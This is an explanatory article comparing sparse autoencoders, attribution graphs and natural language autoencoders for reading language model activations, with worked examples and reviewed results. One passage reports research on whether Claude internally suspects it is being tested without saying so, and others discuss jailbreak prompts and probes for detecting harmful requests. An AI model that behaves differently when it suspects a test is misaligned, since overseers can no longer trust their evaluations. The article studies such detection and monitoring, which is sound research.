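# Sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs and natural language activation explanations: a comparison of three interpretability tools

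## What there is to read inside a language model

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini takes in text and produces more text by performing a very long series of multiplications and additions on lists of numbers. Anyone with full access to the model can print every one of those numbers. Working out what they represent is much harder, because an automatic training process shaped the calculation and nobody assigned a meaning to any part of it.

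Researchers who want to know what a model is representing or computing can now read three main kinds of output: a list of labelled concepts, a graph of causal links between concepts, and a paragraph of English. Each comes from a different tool, but all three tools start from the model's activations.

### From a prompt to an activation

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" as its opening example. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, completes it with "Austin". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters. It then looks up each token's embedding, a fixed list of numbers. Each token position has its own running list, which starts as the embedding, and the rest of the model consists of layers that add to the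 numbers in these lists.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions. Only attention can carry information about "Dallas" to the position of "is", where the model has to predict the next word. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part works on one position at a time. It passes the list through simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and, in the simplest designs, outputs zero when that sum is negative.

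*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running list at each position the residual stream. Both parts of a layer read the stream and add what they compute back to it. So at any depth, the stream equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. Layers never overwrite the stream, but a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and here "Austin" scores highest.

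An activation is the vector of numbers that a model holds at one token position and one layer. This vector has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96 layers, so a ten-token prompt produces 960 activations.

The model could answer the Dallas prompt in two steps, first working out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Or it may have memorised a similar sentence from its training text and skipped the step through Texas. If it does take both steps, something that represents Texas should appear in some of those thousand lists, even though the word "Texas" isn't in the prompt.

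### Concepts as directions

There is no reason to expect that we can find Texas in the residual stream by picking one number in the list, say the 2,017th, and seeing which texts make it large. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space of activations, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model that behaves identically even though every individual number has changed.

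Neurons inside the MLP layers are more likely to be readable individually, because the step that sets negative values to zero acts on each neuron separately. But they are also hard to read. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a tiny language model with one layer and 512 neurons, and describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is usually called polysemantic.

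Most interpretability work therefore looks for directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern of proportions across all the numbers in the list, and a concept counts as strongly present when the activation extends a long way along its pattern. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands close to "queen". Generalised to whole models, the idea is that an activation *h* is roughly a weighted sum,

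*h* ≈ *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + *f*₃*w*₃ + …

where each *w* is the direction for one concept and each *f* is how strongly that concept is present on this input. To estimate one of the strengths, a researcher can take the dot product of the activation with the direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A feature, in the vocabulary of the field, is a learned direction of this kind, usually with a short label attached.

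This is a hypothesis about models, and some evidence is hard to reconcile with it. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss models that arrange the days of the week and the months in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Replacing the circular part of an activation changes the model's answers to simple date questions, so the circle helps determine those answers. Researchers still dispute whether it is a single two-dimensional feature or several one-dimensional features packed together. The word "feature" also has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions and use one, but say they are not very attached to it.

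### How superposition fits more concepts than dimensions

If all directions had to be at right angles, an activation with 4,000 numbers could represent at most 4,000 concepts. A model of general text plausibly needs many more. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model represents more concepts than the activation has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

A small example from Shi and colleagues shows how two numbers can represent three concepts. Each concept is assigned a direction in a plane, with the directions 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the activation's dot products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative values to zero, as a simple neuron would, recovers the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. But if all three concepts are present at equal strength, their directions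 cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when none is present, so no method can tell the two cases apart.

The scheme therefore helps only when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training toy networks to store five features in two numbers. When all the features were always active, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it stored the others too, in directions that partly overlapped. Ordinary text looks sparse (few sentences concern Dallas, and few contain HTTP requests), and a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles. The toy networks demonstrate the effect clearly, but Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much carries over to real models.

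Polysemantic neurons alone do not show that a model uses superposition. If two concepts have perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to two neurons, both neurons will respond to both concepts even though the directions do not overlap. Still, much of the field takes superposition as a working assumption. Under superposition, any reading along one direction also picks up faint contributions from others, called interference. And since the directions can point anywhere and may outnumber the dimensions, researchers have to estimate them from data.

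### Three questions and three tools

We can ask at least three questions about the Dallas prompt. The first is which concepts are present at a given position, such as "Texas" and "capital city". The second is which earlier steps led to which later ones. For example, "Dallas" may have activated "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together may have activated "Austin". The third is how to describe the whole state in words, for example as "a geography fact, about to end in the name of a Texan city". People often confuse these questions. Finding "Texas" among the concepts does not show that it contributed to the answer, and a fluent sentence can summarize the topic fairly without explaining the steps.

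Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are used to find which concepts are present in an activation. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A person or another model then labels the features. The use of SAEs on language models grew quickly in autumn 2023 with two papers, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and a study by Bricken and colleagues, who broke the 512 neurons they studied down into 4,096 features.

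Attribution graphs, which Anthropic applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025, describe the steps in a model's computation on a single prompt. Each graph estimates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. Researchers compute the graphs on a replacement model, a more readable stand-in for the original, so Lindsey and colleagues treat the graphs as hypotheses about the original model. They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

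Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) summarize a language model's activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced them. An NLA is a pair of language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. NLAs are meant to be easier to use than sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which take a trained researcher to interpret.

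### Reading and intervening

All three tools read activations. Intervening means changing an activation while the model is running and watching what happens to the output. In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had no effect on the answer, the swap should have made no difference.

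In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe intervention as the field's standard check for most of its short history. They value it because it does not depend on the explanation being tested. They also note, as a limit of the Dallas experiment, that the researchers manipulated features of the replacement model, although the output came from the real model.

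Information that can be read from a model's neurons can have little effect on its predictions. In experiments that Shi and colleagues review, single neurons reliably detected French text. Deleting one such neuron raised prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

The simplest reading tool is the linear probe. A researcher collects activations from texts with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fits a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the label. Probes take very little compute to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind behind the probes now used to detect misuse in the public version of Gemini. Existing designs worked badly when inputs went from short to long, so the team had to devise new ones. A more serious problem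 is that a probe will use anything that predicts the label. The harmful-request probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. In a chess study that Shi and colleagues cite, probes scored 0.89 at reading castling rights from a network with random weights, which had learned no chess, because castling rights correlate with the move number and the syntax of the transcript. A low score is also weak evidence that a concept is absent, since superposition can store the concept in a form that a non-linear method recovers well but a weighted sum recovers poorly.

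Steering is the simplest way to intervene. In the usual method, set out in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), a researcher averages the activations from two contrasting groups of examples and subtracts one average from the other to get a steering vector. The researcher then adds a multiple of this vector to the residual stream as the model generates text. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a careful version that builds the vector from half of 100 test items, adds it at layer 40 at every token position while the model responds to the other half, and includes a run at strength zero as a control. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that steering leaves the model's weights unchanged and usually needs less data than further training. However, a vector that works on some inputs can fail or even have the opposite effect on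 others, according to earlier work cited in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). Successful steering shows that the direction can influence the behaviour, but not that the researcher has labelled the direction correctly.

### Why there is no answer key

No record exists of what each activation in a language model represents, so nobody can test these tools by comparing their output with such a record. Training adjusts the weights according to the text the model produces, and nobody specifies which internal pattern should stand for Texas. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the NLA method, acknowledges that nobody can check an explanation of an activation directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes.

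The difficulty is greatest for claims about what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude suspects that it is being tested when it does not say so. They could not observe the suspicion directly, so they rewrote test scenarios to look more realistic and checked whether their tool reported less of it, which it did. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state which tracked only how artificial the prompt looked would have changed in the same way. That objection seems right, but the experiment is still good evidence that something in the activation tracks the difference between tests and real use. Whether it should be called a belief remains open.

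There may not be a unique right answer. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. But they see the appearance of similar features in different models as a sign that features are more than an artefact of one network.

Researchers can partly test a tool against known answers in two ways. They can generate artificial activations from directions they choose and see whether the tool recovers them, but this assumes in advance that the data consist of directions. They can also train a model on transcripts of chess or Othello games, where the true position of every piece is known. This checks the tool against facts about the board, but the model may well represent other things that the researchers didn't think to check.

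For ordinary language models, we have only indirect evidence, which varies in strength. Shi and colleagues grade it on a six-level scale. The lowest level is the claim that an activation contains some information about a concept, which a successful probe can support. The fifth level requires an intervention that changes behaviour through the mechanism the researcher proposed, as the swap from Texas to California was meant to do. The sixth requires a feature-based account to predict both the model's internal activity and its outputs in altered situations that were not used to build the account.

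## How a sparse autoencoder lists features, and what the list leaves out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two halves. The encoder takes in an activation and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts both halves until the sum comes close to the original activation while only a few features are active. Labels such as "Texas" are added only after training.

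### From an activation to a short list

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set out the standard design in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For an activation *h*, the two halves compute

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

*ĥ* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*w*ₘ + *b*

The matrix *W*ₑ has one row of weights for each of the *m* features. ReLU sets negative results to zero, so no strength can be negative. The vectors *w* are the features' directions, the *b* terms are constants that training also adjusts, and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has numbers. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google whose activations have 2,304 numbers, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features, of which 80 to 320 were active at a time.

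Training minimises a loss, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the rest is a sparsity penalty whose weight λ the researcher chooses. Without a penalty, a dictionary this large could reconstruct almost anything by using many features at once. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Another popular design, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own threshold and sets any strength below it to zero.

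Suppose an activation is *h* = (1.3, 1.5) and the dictionary has three features: "Texas" with direction (1, 0), "city" with direction (0, 1) and "Texan city" with direction (0.6, 0.8). Let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder, with no constants. The three dot products are 1.3, 1.5 and 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.98. A top-k rule with *k* = 1 keeps only the largest, so the code is (0, 0, 1.98) and the list has one entry, "Texan city". The decoder returns 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.188, 1.584), which leaves an error of (0.112, −0.084) and a summed squared error of 0.0196.

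The code (1.3, 1.5, 0) would reconstruct the activation exactly, but it needs two features and a total strength of 2.8. With λ = 0.1, the one-feature code has a loss of 0.0196 + 0.198 ≈ 0.218 and the two-feature code has a loss of 0.28. With λ = 0.01, the losses are 0.039 and 0.028, so the two-feature code has the lower loss. Whether "Texan city" or "Texas, city" is the better description of the same activation therefore depends partly on a setting the researcher picked.

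Researchers usually report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy.

### How a feature gets its label

The features of a newly trained SAE are numbered directions without labels. To label a feature, a researcher runs the language model over a large body of text, collects the excerpts on which the feature is strongest, and asks a person or another model what the excerpts have in common. With tens of thousands of features to label, researchers nearly always use a model.

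Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a careful version of this. They give the labelling model the top-activating excerpts, some excerpts from each lower band of activation strength, and some random excerpts on which the feature is inactive, and the model writes a description. To score the description, they give a model new excerpts without their activation strengths and ask it to use the description to estimate how active the feature is on each. The score is the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values.

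A high average score for feature labels can still mislead. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which almost every feature detects a specific pair of words, while the few remaining features do all of the reconstruction. Nearly every label would be excellent, but the features that carry the information would be uninterpretable. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

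Individual labels can also be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that a feature automatically labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors" identified Italian examples in one dataset with an AUC of 0.989. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

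*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a recent alternative that trains a language model to label a feature from its decoder direction, without searching a large body of text for excerpts. The method scales the direction to 20% of the average length of the activations at one layer and adds it to the residual stream while the model processes a fixed request for an explanation. It fine-tunes the layers above that point on pairs of directions and existing labels. The model can then label features that were not in its training data.

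The best version uses Gemma 3 27B and 48,000 training pairs. On 1,000 new features with good existing labels, its labels agreed with the existing ones 52.3% of the time, according to a judging model. On 1,000 features that met a stricter quality standard, the figure was 56.1%. Before fine-tuning, agreement was under 2% on both sets. A version built on the much smaller Gemma 3 1B never got above 20% on either.

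Meng and colleagues present the method as a way to fix superficial labels, which describe what the excerpts share instead of what the feature represents. But the labels they trained on came from top-activating excerpts, so the method can inherit those errors, and a new label can match the reference label and still be wrong. In some cases, though, the new label is clearly better. One feature was labeled "lasting, enduring, eternal states", although it always activated most strongly on the token "forever", and the fine-tuned model changed the label to "forever".

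### What is missing from the list

The most obvious omission is the part of the activation that the decoder fails to reconstruct. In the toy example, this residue is (0.112, −0.084), and it has no label. Smith and colleagues measured how much such a residue can matter by training linear probes to detect harmful requests, some on the original activations and some on SAE reconstructions of them. On prompts like those in the training data, the probes' AUCs differed by less than 0.002. On new datasets with new jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safety training), the AUC of the probe trained on reconstructions was 0.048 lower. The SAE had therefore discarded information that the probe needed to generalise. Researchers who edit features often avoid this loss by computing the residue before the edit and adding it back afterwards, so that the rest of the model runs on both the labelled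 and unlabelled parts.

An SAE may learn no feature for a rare concept, because missing a concept that appears in one text in a million barely raises the average loss. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active in each sample, and each direction appeared in somewhere between roughly 1 in 16 and 1 in 300,000 samples. Four popular SAE designs all reached an FVE of about 0.71, but the top-k design recovered only 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Real features may not be scattered at random like these, so the percentages may not carry over. But the experiment shows that an SAE can reach a respectable FVE while missing most of the true directions.

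Something similar seems to happen with real models. Google DeepMind trained its first public SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's own replies. When Smith and colleagues trained these SAEs further on real chat data, they closed about half the gap between SAE features and a linear probe in detecting harmful requests.

Even when a concept gets a feature, the feature may cover less than its label suggests. In feature splitting, an SAE has several narrow features where one might expect a single broad one. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a feature labeled "mentions of living rooms", which had an AUC of 0.99 at finding that phrase in English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations. When they tested the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was most active on the English phrase and completely inactive on the French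 one. That fits splitting by language, though the model may also represent the two phrases separately. Either way, if the feature is inactive on a French text, the text may still mention a living room.

Feature absorption leaves stranger gaps. In the toy example, the activation has a component of 1.3 along the "Texas" direction, yet the strength of the "Texas" feature is zero because the "Texan city" feature already accounts for that component. A researcher who used "Texas" as a detector would find that it worked on texts about Texan oil but failed on texts about Houston, and the label would not show this exception. The sparsity penalty encourages absorption because one active feature usually incurs a smaller penalty than two.

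*Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes Matryoshka SAEs as a direct response to splitting and absorption. They use nested dictionaries. The small inner dictionary has to reconstruct the activation on its own, which helps broad concepts keep their own features, and the larger dictionaries around it add detail. Smith and colleagues thought the design had made substantial progress on absorption. It has not solved the problem of rare concepts, since it was one of the designs that recovered less than a tenth of the directions in the artificial test.

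*Beyond SAEs* also raises the more basic worry that SAE dictionaries are inconsistent. If two training runs give different features, it is hard to say that either has found the model's own concepts, because there is no known correct list of features to check them against. Good benchmark scores don't resolve this problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns in its subtitle that "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility". It reports that one SAE for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.756 on single-feature probing after training on 5 million tokens, and a version trained on 500 million scored 0.805. On targeted edits, the version trained on more data did slightly worse, scoring 0.641 against 0.657.

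Some information may not be stored along single directions. Models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, use a plane. Because an SAE's feature strengths can't be negative, it needs at least three features to cover every point in a plane, and it might well use seven, one for each day. The list could then include "Tuesday, 0.9; Wednesday, 0.4" without showing that the days form a cycle.

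This possibility complicates one attempt to make the lists more readable. Smith and colleagues found that some features are active on more than a tenth of all tokens and are often hard to label, so they changed the sparsity penalty to suppress them. A commenter in the online discussion of their work suggested that such features might be the axes of a common multi-dimensional feature. If so, breaking them into rarer pieces would raise the label scores but make the SAE represent the model less faithfully. A member of the team replied that this was quite plausible.

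Finally, the list doesn't show how its entries are related, such as whether "Texas" helped to produce "Austin" on the Dallas prompt. Features also don't always act independently. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares the effects of deleting features one at a time and in pairs. On one prompt about gendered pronouns, given to Llama-3.1 8B, taking pairs into account removed 77% of the error in a prediction that used only the single-feature effects. The prompt is a selected example, so it doesn't show how common such interactions are. Attribution graphs, which use relatives of SAEs called transcoders, are an attempt to show how features are related.

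### Tests against simpler methods

An imperfect list of features can still be useful, and by 2025 several groups had started asking whether SAEs help with tasks that researchers can score without knowing a model's true features.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They recorded Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each text. To build an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strengths differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activation, including logistic regression, which is a linear probe.

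To avoid giving SAEs credit for lucky wins, they also imagined a practitioner who tries every available method on validation data, keeps the best, and only then looks at the test data. They asked whether this practitioner does better when SAE probes are among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes lowered the average test score slightly.

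That result is not surprising, because a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, and a linear probe has access to all of it. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of the harder conditions that Kantamneni and colleagues tested, although they were expected to do better there because a small set of meaningful features might protect against overfitting. The tests cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, flipped up to half of the labels, and used altered inputs such as translations.

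One of their side results shows how easily an unfair comparison can make SAEs look better than they are. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could take each feature's maximum over the whole text, their win rate rose to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. After the researchers added a baseline that also drew on the whole text, the win rate dropped to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly went away once the team found a strong baseline.

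Even in more recent SAEs, many of the concepts that people care about do not seem to correspond to a single feature. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports results on 113 probing tasks for SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. In one configuration, the average AUC was 0.79 when the probe used one feature and 0.86 when it used five.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features could be used to detect harmful requests. They trained on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks attached, and tested on about 3,900 from other datasets with jailbreaks that were not in training. They included requests that only looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous instruction contains. A linear probe reached an AUC of 0.999 on the other datasets. No single SAE feature could fit the training set. Around 20 features were enough to fit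 it, and these also worked on new prompts of the same type, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the other datasets, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

In 2025 the team announced that it would put less effort into basic SAE research, partly because of this and partly because of other groups' results. It kept SAEs as one tool among others and said the field had probably invested too much in them.

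Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind the NLA paper, thinks we can learn little about SAEs in particular from this kind of test. Even a perfect SAE, with every feature crisp and nothing missing, might give probes that generalise no better than ordinary ones. The experiments test whether a classifier works better when it depends on only a few concepts, and Marks never saw a strong reason to expect that it would. Smith and colleagues concede part of this, writing that they are no longer sure that even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on new data. But a member of the team replied in the discussion that the size of the gap is still evidence against SAEs, because a good dictionary should contain something close to harmful intent if the model has that concept. This inference seems weak to me, since harmful intent may be a blend of many concepts whose boundary depends on who labelled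 the data.

*AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), tests steering as well as detection. It takes 500 concepts from the public labels of SAE features for two Gemma 2 models, and a language model writes example texts with and without each concept. On detection, the SAE feature with the matching label had an average AUC of 0.695. The difference between the average activations on texts with and without the concept, which is commonly used as a steering vector, scored 0.942. Choosing the best SAE feature using the example texts instead of the labels raised the SAE score to 0.917, so bad labels explain most of the shortfall in detection. However, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

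For steering, a judging model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The ratings were combined so that failing any one of these greatly lowered the overall score. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, scored 0.615, the difference of averages scored 0.239, and SAE features scored 0.165. Better feature selection did not help here, since the features chosen from example texts scored 0.157.

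Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. They labelled features with Stack Exchange tags, such as "baseball", by looking for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on the rest. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several of the forums they used, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* but stayed below prompting. However, they filtered out rare tags and features with little effect on the output, then kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags. Their result therefore shows that some SAE features steer well and have accurate labels, but not that a typical feature does. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for checking a label than for running a product.

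### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these tests use SAEs for the wrong job. In each test, the researcher names a concept in advance and then tries to detect it or add it to the output, which can be done well in many ways. SAEs are for cases where nobody knows which concept to look for, because they produce a long list of candidates without needing a concept named first.

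Their main example uses news headlines and data on how many readers clicked on each. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, for instance that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly or using older methods of text analysis, and human raters found them more helpful. Peng and colleagues add that an unreliable feature does less harm here than in detection, because a researcher can check the hypothesis directly on the headlines, without the SAE.

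That is good evidence that SAEs can find patterns in a collection of texts, but weaker evidence that they can reveal what a language model represents, because the hypotheses were about headlines and readers rather than the model.

The negative studies also give the argument some support. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmless from harmful prompts was a feature for question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation. They doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset of human and AI writing, where a punctuation feature reached an AUC of 0.82 because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop.

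But Kantamneni and colleagues then tried to get the same insight without an SAE. They ran their ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and its highest scores were again on punctuation. So even for discovery, SAEs may mostly be more convenient, since their features come with labels and a probe does not. The evidence suggests that a probe can often be enough when the researcher already has two groups of texts to compare. Without two such groups, a probe has nothing to train on. Peng and colleagues' argument is strongest in that case, but there are also fewer direct comparisons of the two methods.

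Marks sees another use for SAEs that the division between known and unknown concepts misses. Sometimes a researcher knows what is wrong but has no data that isolates it. For example, a classifier that predicts people's jobs from their biographies may rely on gender, and gender and job may be confounded throughout the training data. The researcher can use an SAE to find the features whose labels concern gender and switch them off. Marks put only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability in finding unanticipated problems, and more in cases like this one. But deleting gendered words was later found to work well on the same task, and Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed.

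All these uses rely on features having some connection to what the model computes, and the usual scores are poor evidence of that. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with parts of the SAE fixed at random values, or held close to them, and compared them with normal SAEs. The partly random ones scored 0.87 against 0.90 on label quality, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits. These results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they might appear, because the partly random ones could still learn. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, but it could still reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that starting point, and the encoder was free to learn. Even so, a high score isn't enough to show that an SAE has found the model's own features.

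Intervening on features gives more direct evidence of what they do, and *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) shows that this evidence can differ from what the list suggests. The test used GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". An SAE gave 15 features that each responded strongly to a particular name. Deleting one of them reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.73. With all 15 deleted, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly. The features that were most selective for a name tended to have less effect on the answer. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features remained active on much the same names, but their effect on the answer fell substantially.

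## How an attribution graph traces causes, and what it leaves out

To measure how much the "Texas" features contributed to "Austin" on the Dallas prompt, we need to work out how strong the arrows between features should be. This is difficult if we simply train an SAE at every layer and draw arrows between the features.

### Why feature lists don't give a mechanism

Suppose one SAE finds the features "Texas" and "capital" in the activation entering an MLP layer, and a second SAE finds "Austin" in the activation leaving it. Thousands of neurons lie in between. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature is typically a combination of extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. If a neuron outputs zero whenever its inputs sum to a negative number, "Texas" may have no effect on it in one prompt, because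 other inputs hold the sum far below zero, and a strong effect in another. The effect of "Texas" on "Austin" therefore depends on everything else in the activation, so the arrow between them has no fixed weight.

A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the MLP layer itself. An SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation it receives, but a transcoder is trained to predict the MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It is a wider MLP with few active units. Each feature has an encoder direction, which it reads from the residual stream, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the output. The feature applies its nonlinearity between these two steps.

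Anthropic's graphs use a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. A feature belonging to layer ℓ reads the residual stream at that layer but has a separate decoder direction for the MLP output of layer ℓ and of every later layer. If *x*(ℓ) is the residual stream that enters layer ℓ, the feature activations and the reconstructed MLP output are

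*a*(ℓ) = JumpReLU(*W*(ℓ) *x*(ℓ))

*ŷ*(ℓ) = *D*(1→ℓ) *a*(1) + *D*(2→ℓ) *a*(2) + … + *D*(ℓ→ℓ) *a*(ℓ)

where *W* holds the encoder directions and each *D* holds the decoder directions from one layer to another. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token, and leaves a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

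Cross-layer transcoder features write to several layers because models often repeat similar steps from one layer to the next. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, each strengthening the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in layer 1. In one comparison, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

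### Making the stand-in exact for one prompt

The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of all its MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested one built from an 18-layer research model and a transcoder with 10 million features, and its top token matched the original's about 50% of the time. They only used tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes the easy cases, so the match rate on ordinary text should be higher. Still, a model that predicts a different token half the time in these cases isn't good enough to explain the original. The errors build up because small errors at one layer distort the input to the next.

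Researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which exactly reproduces the original model's output on a single prompt. They run the original on that prompt and record its attention patterns, which measure how much each position draws on each earlier one, and its normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the model divides an activation to control its scale. The local replacement model uses these recorded values as constants. At each layer and position, the researchers also add the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction. If the true output is (2.0, 1.0) and the reconstruction is (1.7, 1.1), they add (0.3, −0.1).

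Every activation and output score then matches the original exactly. Even a terrible transcoder would produce this match, with larger corrections. The match holds only for this prompt with nothing altered. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere.

Freezing makes the paths between features linear. Once a feature has written its vector to the residual stream, the vector can reach a later feature only through additions and multiplications by constants. An attention head with a frozen pattern takes a fixed weighted average and applies a fixed matrix, and normalisation divides by a fixed number. The original MLP layers, which are nonlinear, are no longer on the path. The only nonlinear step left is the threshold inside each feature.

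### One edge, worked through

The graph has four kinds of node: active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, possible output tokens, and error nodes, which hold the corrections. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the weight

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*)

where *a*(*s*) is the activation of the source and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the amount by which one unit of it raises the target's input. To get *w*, researchers add up the contributions of every linear route from one to the other.

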